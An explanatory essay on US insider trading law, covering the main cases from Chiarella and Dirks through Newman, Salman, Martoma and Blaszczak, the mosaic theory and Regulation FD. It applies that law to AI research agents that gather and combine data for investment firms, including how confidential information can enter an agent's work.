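# Where public research ends and inside information begins for AI analyst agents

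## What insider trading law forbids and what a research agent does

Insider trading is the buying or selling of shares or other securities by someone who holds important confidential information and breaches a duty, or deceives somebody, in using it. Professional investors spend heavily to learn things other investors don't know, and in the United States they may trade on most of what they find. Some of that work now goes to research agents, which are systems built on a language model that search, collect and combine sources and report findings on which someone may trade. An agent can process more filings, web pages and purchased data in an afternoon than an analyst can in a month. Most of its findings are ordinary research, but some may rest on material nonpublic information (MNPI), which is information not generally available to investors that a reasonable investor would consider important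 in deciding whether to trade. Whether a trade on MNPI breaks the law depends largely on how the trader obtained it.

### The elements of a case

*The Law of Insider Trading* (Bondi and Wheatley, 2023) notes that no federal statute explicitly prohibits insider trading. Courts built the prohibition case by case from the general ban on securities fraud in section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under that section in 1942. The government therefore has to prove fraud, and it isn't enough to show that one side of a trade knew more than the other.

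Michael, Griswold and colleagues, in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a July 2026 memo from the law firm Skadden, break the offence into five elements and apply them to AI tools:

- **A purchase or sale of securities.** An investor who learns good news and simply keeps the shares has generally not broken the rule.
- **"On the basis of" the information.** The SEC counts a trader who was aware of the information at the time of the trade. Some courts want proof that the trader used it, a dispute that matters a good deal once a model does the reading.
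- **Information that is both material and nonpublic.**
- **Breach of a duty of trust or confidence.** The duty may run to the company, to its shareholders or to the source of the information.
- **Scienter**, the guilty state of mind: intent or, in many courts, recklessness.

The SEC's Rule 10b5-1 covers trading on material nonpublic information in breach of a duty owed "directly, indirectly, or derivatively" (eCFR, *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*). Deception can also make trading illegal without such a breach. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that a hacker who misrepresents his identity to get unreleased earnings may commit securities fraud even though he owes no one a duty of loyalty.

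An agent that covers several markets will encounter different rules for tender offers and commodity futures. For tender offers (public bids to buy a company's shares directly from its shareholders), Bondi and Wheatley note that SEC Rule 14e-3 makes trading on inside information unlawful even if no one breached a fiduciary duty. The rules for commodity futures are looser. The commodities statute has no general ban on insider trading, and a grain company may hedge on private knowledge of its own position, since futures markets exist partly for that purpose.

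### Why better information is not enough

The case that settled this concerned a man named Chiarella, who worked in the composing room of Pandick Press, a financial printer in New York, in 1975 and 1976. Companies planning takeovers sent their announcements there with blanks or false names in place of both companies' names, and supplied the true names only on the night of the final printing. Chiarella worked out the targets from other details in the documents, bought their shares, and sold right after the bids became public. He made slightly more than $30,000 in 14 months. A jury convicted him on 17 counts.

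In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Chiarella's conviction. The trial judge had in effect told the jury that Chiarella owed a duty to everyone in the market, and that using important secret information other traders could not get was enough for guilt. The appeals court had relied on a narrower duty, which applied to anyone who *regularly* receives such information. Justice Powell, writing for the majority, rejected both theories. He held that silence is fraud only when the silent party has a duty to speak, and that this duty comes from a relationship of trust between the two sides of the trade. Chiarella was not the sellers' agent or fiduciary and had never dealt with them. Powell added that neither Congress nor the SEC had ever adopted a "parity-of-information rule". Congress even lets a bidder buy up to 5% of its target's stock before disclosing its plans,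 although those plans are highly valuable secret information.

Corporate insiders do have the duty. The SEC held in *Cady, Roberts* (1961) that an insider who knows something material about his own company must either disclose it or not trade its shares. He has this duty because the company gave him the information for its own purposes and he would be trading against its shareholders. Lawyers call this the classical theory. It covers directors, officers, and agents of the company such as its investment bankers.

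The printer's victory left open whether Chiarella had defrauded the bidders, whose documents he was handling in confidence. The government made that argument, but the jury never heard it, so the U.S. Supreme Court declined to rule on it. Justice Stevens, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the Court had not necessarily approved of what Chiarella did. Chief Justice Burger dissented. He thought an investor should keep an advantage won by skill or hard work and lose one obtained by unlawful means. The law later moved much of the way toward Burger's position. As Manabat recounts in *Artificial Insider*, the Court in 1997 accepted the misappropriation theory, under which trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source is fraud. Chiarella would probably lose today, both because of that theory and because four of his five deals were tender offers, which Rule 14e-3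 now covers.

Chiarella inferred the names, which is also how a research agent gets many of its results. The justices argued about the documents he started from and about whom he owed confidentiality or disclosure, and their opinions didn't depend on how clever the inference was. An agent that checks only whether a finding is secret and important is applying roughly the jury instruction that led to the reversal of his conviction, and it would throw out a lot of lawful research.

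### How important is "material"?

The test for whether a fact is material comes from *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a proxy statement, the document a company sends its shareholders before a vote. An appeals court had called a fact material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. Justice Marshall thought this standard was too low because nervous managers would bury shareholders in trivia. Under his test, a fact is material if it is substantially likely that a reasonable shareholder *would* give it weight in choosing how to vote, even if it would not change the vote. He also described a material fact as one the shareholder would have seen as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available.

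In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court weighed an omission against the total mix of information. The proxy statement left out that the president of the acquiring company, National, was also chairman of the company it was buying. But the same document disclosed that National owned 34% of the target's shares and had put five of the ten directors on its board, and that this man was both National's president and one of the five. Given those disclosures, the Court would not call the missing title so obviously important that reasonable minds could not differ. The same comparison applies to an agent's findings. For example, a leaked store count adds little if three analysts have already published good estimates.

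Materiality is harder to judge for events that may never happen. Basic Incorporated, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger talks or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its stock. Representatives of Combustion Engineering had been meeting and calling its officers since 1976, and in December 1978 Basic's board endorsed their offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in between sued. The company argued that merger talks were immaterial until the two sides agreed on price and structure. In *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule, extended the TSC test to Rule 10b-5, and told courts to balance the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude for the company. The opinion quotes an earlier judge, Henry Friendly, who called being bought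 out the most important event in a small corporation's life, "to wit, its death". News of a merger can therefore become material early, even though most merger talks fail.

NYU Law's summary of the case, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, describes the test for materiality as probability multiplied by magnitude, which is a handy way to think about it. Suppose a company's shares are worth $50 if nobody bids, and an agent finds good evidence of a 20% chance of a takeover at $70, a 40% premium. The expected gain is 0.20 × 40% = 8%, or $4 a share. If the share price already reflects a 5% chance of a takeover, it is $51, and the evidence is worth $3 a share, a little under 6%. Most investors would want to know that, and a court could well find it material.

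But no fixed percentage separates material information from immaterial information. The opinion calls for "balancing", and the U.S. Supreme Court quoted with approval an advisory committee's view that nobody can translate materiality into a numerical formula. An 80% chance of a 10% premium also comes to 8%, and a jury might see it quite differently. The 20% is itself a guess. A jury looks at evidence of how serious the talks were, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations, after everyone knows whether the deal went through. Among the earlier decisions that the Court cited, one had found talks material while the merger was still less than probable. Another had found an offer to negotiate immaterial when the target never acknowledged it and the bidder dropped it two days later. An agent can use the product to rank what a lawyer should see first, but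 using it to clear a finding for trading is a much worse idea.

In a footnote, the Court expressly left earnings forecasts out of its ruling on uncertain events, though they are among the most common things people would ask a research agent for. The general total-mix test still applies to forecasts, but with less guidance. The Court also accepted, in another footnote, that trading by insiders can indicate that the information was material. By the same logic, a fund that doubles its position minutes after its agent opens a document will have trouble arguing that the document was immaterial.

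### When information counts as public

Courts have used two tests for whether information is public, and they can lead to different results. Under the first, which Bondi and Wheatley trace to one set of decisions, information is public once somebody has released it in a way that makes it available to investors at large. The standard example is an SEC filing. Under the second, information is public once trading has pushed it fully into the share price, even if only a few people know it, because nobody can make any more money from it. The SEC has stuck to the first test, wide dissemination.

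Under the dissemination test, a press release takes time to become public. In a 1968 case, an appeals court said that insiders should have waited until the news could be expected on the Dow Jones wire, and later decisions have accepted waits of anywhere from fifteen minutes to several days. The waiting period applies to people who already have a duty, so a director's agent would have to wait. An outside fund owes the company no duty, so its agent is generally free to trade on a press release one second after it appears.

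Obscure pages are a harder case for research agents, which are good at finding them. A former FBI agent used confidential information about companies under investigation to bet against their shares, and argued on appeal that much of it was already public. The appeals court upheld a jury instruction that information is not public merely because someone who knows where to look could find it; it has to be readily available or broadly disseminated. The court added that the instruction might not suit every case. Bondi and Wheatley think the instruction looks outdated, because a search engine arguably makes a single post on an obscure website readily available. Research agents strengthen that argument, though a page that only a very persistent agent can find is hardly broadly disseminated. An insider's confirmation of a public rumour can also be inside information. In another case, the press had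 already reported talk of a takeover, but the court still upheld the conviction of a man who traded after an insider privately confirmed the rumour and named the target.

Some information is public even though nobody has published it. An investor who stands on a public road and counts the trucks leaving a warehouse may trade on the count, even if the price does not yet reflect it. By contrast, a card-spending data set that a vendor sells to forty funds is hardly available to investors at large, and it may well be material. Under *Chiarella*, a fund can still trade on it lawfully if nobody breached a duty or lied in collecting and selling it. An agent therefore has reason to check where nonpublic data came from, but not to reject it only because it is nonpublic.

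### What the agent does, and where restricted information gets in

Hard evidence on how investment firms use these agents is limited. Manabat reports that Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, estimates that it saves more than 20% of staff time each week on AI-assisted tasks. The figure comes from a customer page for Claude, the model the fund uses, and doesn't show what the tools read. Michael and colleagues describe firms using language models on data sets too large for people to review. They knew of no reported case about insider trading by or through an AI model.

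A research agent's work follows a fairly standard course. For example, a portfolio manager might ask it whether a listed restaurant chain will beat its revenue forecast this quarter.

The agent first plans by splitting the question into parts (number of restaurants, customer traffic, prices, orders through the app) and choosing a tool for each. It may already have restricted information at this point, because the manager has pasted in an email from a friend at the chain or because the system keeps notes from earlier jobs.

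The agent then searches the open web and any internal files the firm has connected. The internal files carry a risk that Michael and colleagues call cross-deal contamination. If a firm loads documents from several live deals into one shared knowledge base, an agent working on the restaurant chain can retrieve a confidential memo about a bid for it without anyone intending it to. Next, the agent fetches material by opening pages and downloading files. It may reach a login screen, or a results page that the company has put on its server but not yet announced.

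The agent may also buy data or query data that the firm already licenses, such as card spending, app usage or transcripts of calls with industry experts. Each source comes with promises about how it will be used. The vendor may have told the people or companies behind the data that it would never use their figures this way, and the firm may have signed a confidentiality agreement that forbids using deal information for any financial benefit, including from trading any company's shares.

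Extraction probably does the most to hide a problem, even though it looks harmless. The agent turns a forty-page document into three numbers and a sentence, and leaves out the "confidential" stamp, the embargo date and the licence terms unless someone has built the system to keep them. These details are part of the information's provenance, the record of where it came from, how someone obtained it and what restrictions it carries. Without that record, when the agent reaches the combining step, the numbers look exactly like numbers from a public filing, and the model weighs them all into one estimate.

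The manager finally reads a short report that forecasts, with moderate confidence, revenue about 4% above consensus. Thirty-nine of the forty inputs might be filings, menu prices and licensed data, while the other might be a call transcript in which the chain's regional finance director remarked on how the quarter was going.

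## Tips from insiders: Dirks v. SEC and the cases that followed

The restaurant chain's regional finance director may be a tipper, someone who passes on inside information. The fund that trades on his remark would then be his tippee, the recipient of that information. The fund has no duty to the chain's shareholders, so under *Chiarella* it starts out free to trade. Courts had to explain how another person's breach could take that freedom away. Since 1983, their answer has depended on what the tipper gained by talking.

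### The Equity Funding fraud

Raymond Dirks analysed insurance stocks at a New York brokerage. In March 1973 Ronald Secrist, a former officer of Equity Funding of America, told him the company had vastly overstated its assets. Secrist said employees had already complained to regulators, who had done nothing, and he urged Dirks to verify the fraud and make it public. Dirks went to the company's headquarters in Los Angeles, where senior managers denied the fraud but some employees confirmed it. He also pressed the *Wall Street Journal*'s bureau chief there to write the story. The bureau chief doubted such a large fraud could have gone unnoticed and worried about libel.

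Meanwhile Dirks was telling clients what he had heard. Neither he nor his firm held Equity Funding shares, but five investment advisers he talked to sold more than $16 million of them. Within two weeks the price fell from $26 to under $15 and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading. California's insurance authorities then impounded the company's records and found the fraud. The SEC later ruled that Dirks had aided securities fraud, reasoning that anyone who knowingly gets confidential information from an insider must either publish it or not trade. It only censured him, since he had helped expose the company's fraud.

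The Supreme Court cleared Dirks by six votes to three in *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983). Justice Powell, who wrote the majority opinion as he had in *Chiarella*, thought the SEC was reviving the equal-information rule that the Court had just rejected in that case. Analysts routinely question company officers, and he feared that a duty triggered merely by hearing inside information would discourage useful work. In his view, a tippee takes on the insider's duty only if the insider broke it by talking and the tippee "knows or should know" about the breach. An insider breaks the duty by talking only if he personally benefits from doing so, directly or indirectly.

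Powell's examples of a benefit included money and a better reputation that will lead to future earnings. The relationship between the insider and the recipient might also suggest a quid pro quo, or an intention to benefit the recipient. A gift of information to a relative or friend who trades also counts, because it resembles a trade by the insider himself followed by a gift of the profits.

Secrist and the employees received nothing for the information and didn't intend it as a gift to Dirks. They wanted to expose a fraud, so they hadn't breached a duty, and Dirks therefore inherited none from them. Dirks's own gain didn't affect the result, although one client had promised about $25,000 in commissions.

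The SEC objected that people could nearly always invent a business reason for a leak. Powell replied that courts would look at objective facts such as payments and relationships. Justice Blackmun's dissent made an objection that is harder to answer, that a shareholder loses the same amount whatever the insider's motive. He added that Dirks's clients had shifted their losses onto buyers who knew nothing of the allegations. Dirks had given the full allegations to clients who held the stock and a vaguer version to others. Powell conceded that lawful trading of this kind might still fall below ethical standards, but he wanted a rule that analysts could follow.

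Scholars still argue about whether he produced one. Davis, in *The Misconceived Personal-Benefit Requirement of Insider Trading Law*, thinks the requirement rests on a mistaken premise about why insiders are liable. Vollmer (2021), in *Explaining Dirks*, went through the drafts in Powell's papers and concluded that courts have since stretched "benefit" too far.

### Résumé advice, church friends and brothers

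The rule became harder to apply when prosecutors charged traders who had never dealt with the insider. In 2008 a group of analysts at hedge funds and investment firms shared earnings figures from Dell and the chipmaker NVIDIA before the companies released them. Rob Ray, who worked in investor relations at Dell, gave figures to an analyst named Sandy Goyal. Goyal passed them to Jesse Tortora at the fund Diamondback, who told his manager, Todd Newman, and an analyst at the fund Level Global. That analyst told his own manager, Anthony Chiasson. NVIDIA's figures reached the two managers in four steps, starting with an employee in its finance unit who told a man he knew from church. Newman's fund made about $4 million on the trades and Chiasson's about $68 million. A jury convicted both men, and the judge sentenced Newman to four and a half years in prison and Chiasson to six and a half.

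The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed the convictions in *United States v. Newman* (2014). It thought the evidence of a benefit was far too weak. Goyal had edited Ray's résumé and given him career advice, but he routinely did that for colleagues and had started helping Ray more than a year before the tips. The two men in the NVIDIA chain were casual acquaintances. If favours like these counted, the judges wrote, "practically anything would qualify". They would infer a benefit from a friendship only if the friendship was "meaningfully close" and led to an exchange that offered at least a potential gain of money or something similarly valuable.

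The court also found no evidence that the managers knew the insiders had received any benefit. A tippee who knows only that the information was confidential isn't guilty, because under *Dirks* the insider's benefit is part of the breach. Chiasson had heard that Goyal had a contact inside Dell, and that the NVIDIA figures would come through a friend of a friend of Tortora's. Even the analysts who passed the tips along, and who testified for the government, didn't know what the insiders had received.

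Prosecutors argued that the figures were so exact and so well timed that the managers must have known. In its 2014 opinion, the Second Circuit responded with an example from Goyal's own spreadsheet. In January 2008, without inside information, his model predicted Dell revenue of $16.071 billion for the quarter reported in May. Dell reported $16.077 billion, a difference of about 0.04%, and his earnings-per-share estimate was right to the cent. Dell's investor relations staff also regularly gave favoured investors hints about such numbers. The judges accepted that some information is so detailed that it obviously comes from inside, but they didn't think these figures were. They added that nobody can infer from detail alone why the source talked. An agent that screens for suspiciously accurate numbers would therefore flag a good deal of honest modelling, and the screen would reveal nothing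 about any benefit to the source.

Two years later the Supreme Court rejected part of *Newman*. Maher Kara, an investment banker, had been telling his older brother Michael about mergers before they became public. According to the opinion, as quoted in Posner (2016), he sometimes used code words and sometimes, to avoid detection, chose deals he wasn't working on. Without telling Maher, Michael passed the tips to Bassam Salman, Michael's friend and Maher's brother-in-law. Salman argued that Maher had received nothing of value. The justices upheld his conviction 8–0 (SCOTUSblog, *Salman v. United States*, 2016), because a gift of information to a relative who trades is itself a benefit to the giver. Maher had once offered Michael money and Michael had asked for a tip instead, which makes it unusually easy to compare the tip to a cash gift.

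The decision did not change *Newman*'s knowledge requirement. Haynes Boone (2016) notes that Salman knew the tips came from his brother-in-law, even though they reached him through someone else. It adds that the Court never explained how close a "close friend" has to be. A benefit outside the family can still be fairly modest. After *Newman*, the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a technology executive who had received investment advice in return for his tips (National Law Review, *Second Circuit Rejects Riley Appeal over Personal-Benefit Standard for Insider Trading*).

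### Experts paid by the hour

Expert networks are firms that sell investors calls with people who know an industry. Davidowitz's *Abandoning the ‘Mosaic Theory’* gives the example of pharmaceutical investors who want to talk to doctors. Many such calls are harmless, since a surgeon who explains how hospitals choose between two implants is selling general knowledge. But some experts work for or advise the companies under discussion, and the client is paying for their time. An expert can count as an insider without being an employee. Under a footnote in *Dirks*, outside lawyers, accountants and consultants can owe shareholders the same duty if the company gave them information in confidence for its own purposes.

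Sometimes the expert is a go-between. Winifred Jiau, a consultant for a network called Primary Global Research, obtained unpublished results from employees of chip companies and sold them to hedge fund managers for fees that would have looked to an outsider like an ordinary research bill. She had promised the employees inside information for their own trading, and one of them gained access to an investment club whose members discussed stock tips. The *Newman* judges, though otherwise sceptical about such benefits, cited her case as an example of a real one.

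Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at the hedge fund SAC Capital, got his information directly from Sidney Gilman, a doctor who chaired the safety committee for a trial of an Alzheimer's drug. Martoma paid for about 43 consultations with him at around $1,000 an hour. In July 2008 Gilman told him the trial's disappointing results shortly before they were presented publicly. The fund sold its holdings in the drug's makers and bet against their shares, making about $80 million and avoiding about $195 million in losses.

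The jury that convicted Martoma received its instructions before *Newman* tightened the test. On appeal, the Second Circuit first held in *United States v. Martoma* (2017) that the reasoning in *Salman* had done away with the "meaningfully close" requirement. The dissenting judge objected that this removed most of the limit the benefit rule was supposed to impose. The panel then withdrew its opinion and issued another in 2018, a step the CLS Blue Sky Blog called fairly unusual.

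The new opinion depends on how to read one sentence in *Dirks*, where Powell mentions a relationship that suggests a quid pro quo, then adds "an intention to benefit the particular recipient". The majority decided that this intention is enough on its own, without a close friendship or anything in return. The dissent thought the intention had to come from a relationship. The majority found the jury instructions faulty but let the conviction stand because Martoma had paid Gilman for dozens of calls. The dissenting judge answered that Gilman wasn't paid for the particular tips, as LexPlug's *United States v. Martoma* also records. A fund that uses expert calls would be reckless to rely on the distinction between paying for calls and paying for particular tips.

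### Fraud charges without a benefit

Prosecutors may be able to avoid the benefit question by charging wire fraud or securities fraud under Title 18, the federal criminal code, instead of Section 10(b) of the 1934 Act. These Title 18 offences cover schemes to take someone's money or property by deceit. Powell derived the benefit test from a purpose of the 1934 Act, which was to stop insiders using company information for personal advantage. Under Title 18, the government can argue that leaking confidential information is more like embezzlement, which is theft even if the employee gives all the money away.

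Christopher Worrall's case tested this argument. He worked at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that sets the rates the US government's health programmes pay for treatment. Between 2009 and 2014 he told David Blaszczak, a former colleague who had become a hedge fund consultant, about planned changes to those rates. Blaszczak passed the plans on to partners at the fund Deerfield, which bet against companies that stood to lose from them. The judge told the jury to look for a benefit when deciding the Title 15 securities fraud counts, but not the other charges. The jury acquitted all the defendants of the Title 15 counts and convicted each of them of at least some of the other charges.

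In 2019 the Second Circuit upheld the convictions by two votes to one. The court held that the agency's plans were property and that the benefit test didn't apply to the Title 18 charges, as Dechert's *Don't Trade on Me* (2023) recounts. In *Second Circuit Allows Insider Trading to Be Proven Without Personal Benefit* (2020), Ascher, Barkow and colleagues expected the ruling to make prosecutions easier.

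In 2020 the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of New Jersey officials who had closed access lanes to a bridge to punish a mayor. The justices held that deciding who may use a lane is an exercise of regulatory power, and that taking over that decision doesn't take the government's property. They sent Blaszczak's case back to be reconsidered in light of that ruling, and the Justice Department conceded that the property charges could no longer stand.

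A divided Second Circuit panel agreed in *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), contrasting CMS with a newspaper publisher, whose stock in trade is confidential information that it gathers at a cost and sells. CMS sells nothing, and a leak doesn't directly cost the government money or stop CMS from adopting, changing or dropping the planned rule.

The ruling gives traders limited protection. It concerns an agency's regulatory plans, whereas a company's unpublished earnings look much more like the publisher's property. Prosecutors can still bring Title 15 charges over government leaks, and the Justice Department did not rule out that some agency information has economic value in the agency's hands.

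Whether Title 18 charges require a benefit is unsettled now that the Supreme Court has vacated the 2019 judgment. In 2022 two of the three judges voiced concern about bringing such charges without a benefit, though Proskauer's *Second Circuit Questions Use of Criminal Insider-Trading Statute* (2022) notes that their remarks weren't binding. In an Illinois case that Carlton Fields describes, a jury convicted a tippee but acquitted the alleged tipper, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tippee's guilt derives from the tipper's. Manabat (2026) still treats *Dirks* as the source of tippee liability and reports that neither Congress nor the SEC has made an insider trading rule specifically for AI.

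### What an agent could know about a tip

To apply *Dirks*, an agent would have to know what duty the source owed his employer, why he talked and what he got for it, but it usually has only text to work from.

A transcript of an expert call is the easiest case. It often gives the expert's employer and job, and the agent can assume the expert was paid. If the restaurant chain's finance director says on a call that the unreported quarter is running ahead of plan, the agent has evidence that an insider disclosed a confidential fact for a fee. The agent can't see his employment contract, but it doesn't need to before stopping to ask a lawyer. A remark by the chain's investor relations officer is different, since she is probably speaking for the company and gains nothing personally. The company may have broken Regulation FD, the SEC rule that makes companies publish material information they give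 to analysts, but that alone wouldn't make the fund a tippee of a fraudulent leak.

Suppose the same figure appears in an anonymous forum post by somebody who claims to work in the chain's accounts department. The author could be an employee, or a short seller who made the number up. A real employee may be a whistleblower like Secrist, or may have posted out of boredom. The agent sees no sign of a payment or a gift to a friend, and a post on an open forum may already be public. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that the author received a benefit, and even more to prove that the reader knew of one. A closed group where members post their employers' numbers in return for other people's is much riskier, because *Dirks* treats reciprocal information as a form of payment, and that is roughly what Jiau offered her sources. So an agent that reads forums should record what the post says, who can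 join the forum, and what members are expected to contribute.

A summary from another agent may be the hardest to judge. It might contain only the claim that "industry checks" point to revenue 4% above consensus. The agent that reads it has even less information about the source than Chiasson, who at least knew that somebody was talking to Dell. Software also makes it easy to add intermediaries. If one agent reads the transcript, a second condenses it and a third writes the report, the portfolio manager can be several steps removed from the finance director within a minute. Whether the law would treat the firm as knowing what its first agent read is a separate question.

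### Does the test reward distance?

Traders have a reason not to ask about a source if knowing less makes them safer. DLA Piper (2014) predicted that *Newman* would lead to fewer prosecutions when several intermediaries separated the source from the trader. The judges said they could find no earlier case of a court holding such remote tippees criminally liable. Chiasson's fund made $68 million on information an insider had leaked, and he went free partly because nobody had told him much about the leak.

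The defence of the rule is that criminal law normally requires people to know the facts that make their conduct a crime. Distance from the insider doesn't protect a trader by itself, as Salman's conviction shows. Courts also treat a trader who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if he knew it, and in a civil case the SEC can rely on the "should know" part of the *Dirks* standard. But in a criminal trial the government has to prove knowledge beyond reasonable doubt. A trader who was careful not to ask can be hard to distinguish from one who had no reason to ask, so the objection seems largely right about criminal liability.

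It has less force against a firm that runs agents. The case against Newman relied heavily on what cooperating analysts remembered, whereas agents can log every message they exchange. A firm that set its agents to strip out sources would give prosecutors good evidence of deliberate avoidance. The SEC could also bring a case against the firm without proof of an illegal tip. Bondi and Wheatley explain that registered investment advisers must have a policy on the use of MNPI, and that the SEC has brought cases over inadequate policies.

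When an agent passes on a number, it should also report the source's job, the reason for the conversation and any payment. If a summary arrives without these details, the receiving agent should go back to the transcript before anyone trades.

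## The mosaic theory in court: the Galleon trial and the Florida rail yard

The finance director's remark is one of forty inputs to the agent's forecast for the restaurant chain. Some of the others may be nonpublic too, such as a branch manager's comment that Tuesdays have been slow, but nobody would trade on that alone. Under the mosaic theory, an analyst may combine public facts with immaterial nonpublic ones and trade on the conclusion, even if the conclusion is material. This follows from the elements of the offence. A trivial fact isn't material, so passing it on isn't an illegal tip, and an outside analyst who works out something important from it owes the company's shareholders no duty to keep quiet. The theory doesn't protect a trader who also holds material nonpublic information that somebody wrongly obtained or passed on, even if all the other inputs are harmless.

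### Contact lenses and dog food

The theory grew out of disputes about what company managers could tell analysts. Bausch & Lomb, an optical manufacturer, got permission in March 1971 to sell the first soft contact lens in the United States, and by the following January its shares had risen from $46 to $194.75. Then the press reported bacterial contamination in another company's soft lens, the *Wall Street Journal* wrote that DuPont would enter the market, and the shares dropped sharply. In March 1972 the chairman, Daniel Schuman, agreed to meet several worried analysts.

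Schuman told the analysts that the number of warranty cards customers were returning had stopped growing, suggesting that lens sales had flattened, and that two new products would miss the first quarter. He added that two weeks of warranty cards were a poor basis for a forecast. The analysts responded very differently. One stuck to his advice to buy, and his firm bought 850 shares for clients. At another firm, which held 72,000 shares, one analyst wanted to sell them all and his colleague wanted to sell only a third. The firm sold them all after the colleague went on holiday.

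David MacCallum, an analyst at a third firm, had already decided to withdraw his buy recommendation when he met Schuman on 16 March. After the meeting he told his firm's trading desk about the decision and cut his earnings forecast for the quarter to between 60 and 70 cents a share. Traders were soon repeating a rumour that the company had leaked a forecast of 60 cents. Schuman was upset and telephoned MacCallum to say that 70 to 80 cents was more likely, then rang again a few minutes later to change it to 65 to 75. He also gave the figures to a *Wall Street Journal* columnist.

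The SEC sued, and in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Bausch & Lomb Incorporated* (1977) the Second Circuit agreed with the trial court that the earnings forecast was material and that most of the rest was irrelevant or already public. The judges accepted that managers may give analysts nonpublic information that merely fills "interstices in analysis", a phrase from a 1971 SEC decision. They rejected as facile the SEC's argument that everything Schuman disclosed must have been material because the share price fell 11¾ points that day. About 95% of the day's sales came before he telephoned MacCallum, and one investor had sold 100,000 shares, nearly a third of the volume, only because a competitor was moving into soft lenses. The judges refused the SEC an injunction because Schuman seemed unlikely to make such a disclosure again.

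The same court used the word "mosaic" in *Elkind v. Liggett & Myers* (1980), which Justia reproduces. Liggett sold J&B whisky and Alpo dog food. On 10 July 1972, a Liggett official confirmed to an analyst that whisky sales were slowing because of earlier stockpiling, that a rival product from Campbell's was hurting Alpo, and that preliminary earnings would come out in a week. The court held that none of this was material. Analysts already knew about both brands, the official gave no figures, and institutions that heard the news held 600,000 shares and didn't sell any.

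A week later another analyst, Robert Cummins, asked Liggett's chief financial officer whether second-quarter earnings might be down, and then whether that was a good possibility. The officer answered yes both times and asked him to keep it confidential. The two analysts sent out nearly identical messages afterwards, which gave the court considerable doubt about whether this tip was material. It found that the tip was material, partly because the request for secrecy suggested that earnings were worse than people expected. An agent that extracts "second-quarter earnings probably down" from a transcript but drops the request for secrecy would discard evidence the judges relied on.

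The judges wrote that a skilled analyst may combine "seemingly inconsequential data" with public information into a mosaic that reveals something material. This was partly a warning to managers, who could give away more than they realised in a private meeting. Both appeals concerned the companies' liability. An analyst's freedom to trade on a finished mosaic rests more on *Chiarella* and *Dirks*, which require a breach of duty for insider trading liability.

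### Regulation FD and the hundred phone calls

In 2000 the SEC wrote a rule for these private conversations. Companies had been warning favoured analysts about coming earnings before telling everyone else. The proposal drew nearly 6,000 comment letters, mostly from individual investors who wanted the practice to stop. Regulation FD (for Fair Disclosure) applies when a company's senior officials, or staff who regularly talk to investors, give MNPI to market professionals or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it. If they do so intentionally, the company must publish the information at the same time. If they do so unintentionally, the company must publish it within 24 hours of a senior official realising, or by the time the New York Stock Exchange next opens if that is later.

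The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the release that introduced Regulation FD, gives the clearest official statement of the mosaic theory. A company may give an analyst an immaterial fact even if, "unbeknownst to the issuer", it completes a mosaic that is material. Materiality depends on what a reasonable investor would make of the fact, so it doesn't become material because a particular analyst saw more in it. But a company can't make material information immaterial by breaking it into small pieces. An official who privately tells an analyst that earnings will be above, below or even in line with forecasts has probably broken the rule, and a hint can also break it.

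These limits apply when authorised people speak for the company. An employee who leaks in breach of his duty isn't acting for the company, so the ordinary law on tips covers his leak instead of Regulation FD.

A research agent could run into trouble by collecting many facts that are immaterial individually but material together. Davidowitz quotes the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, who observed that one Gap store's sales aren't material but that figures from enough stores might be. Suppose sales growth at a chain's individual restaurants varies around the chain's average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. One manager's figure is then a poor guide to the whole chain, but the average of 100 randomly chosen restaurants has a standard error of 10 ÷ √100 = 1 point, which is precise enough to trade on. An agent that can telephone 100 managers in an afternoon could therefore closely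 estimate the company's unpublished sales growth, even though no one told it anything important.

It is hard to say whether the mosaic theory covers this. No official broke up a material figure, since each manager disclosed only his own. A prosecutor would reply that the agent collected the company's confidential sales figure piece by piece. *Bausch & Lomb* and *Elkind* offer little help because the analysts in those cases spoke to one or two senior people. In the later Capital One case, a trader named Huang argued unsuccessfully that his data covered only a small share of retailers' sales. A fund would be wise to treat the 100 answers as a single piece of information when judging whether they are material.

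The reasonable investor may also change if ordinary investors come to rely on research agents. A detail that means something only to a specialist today could then become material, and companies would have to stop disclosing it privately.

Davidowitz rejects the theory altogether, arguing that it amounts to illegal insider trading because the fragments come from insiders and courts have been taking a broader view of what is material. Davidowitz cites three defendants who tried the defence before juries and lost. The best known is Raj Rajaratnam, whose trial supports the argument less than it first appears to.

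### The Galleon trial

Rajaratnam founded the Galleon Group of hedge funds and went on trial in Manhattan in March 2011. McCool (2011), in *Rajaratnam lawyer*, put the alleged illicit profit at $45 million. Rajaratnam's defence lawyer, John Dowd, told the jury that the trades came from "shoe-leather research, diligence and hard work", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trial of Galleon’s Raj Rajaratnam centers on research methods, insider trading* (2011). Dowd spoke for more than 90 minutes and showed slides meant to prove that newspapers, analysts and the companies had already published the alleged tips. Courthouse News quotes him: "If the information is public, there is no case here."

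The mosaic defense had some basis. Galleon employed many analysts, who pooled what they knew at morning meetings, and some had recommended the shares in question for ordinary reasons. But the FBI had tapped Rajaratnam's mobile phone, and prosecutors used 45 recorded calls, according to Morvillo Abramowitz's *Rajaratnam Appeal* (2013). In one, he said that a Goldman Sachs board member had told him the bank would lose $2 a share. Anil Kumar, a director at the consulting firm McKinsey, testified that he had sold Rajaratnam secrets about McKinsey's clients. The money went to offshore accounts as "consulting" fees, then back into Galleon under the name of Kumar's housekeeper.

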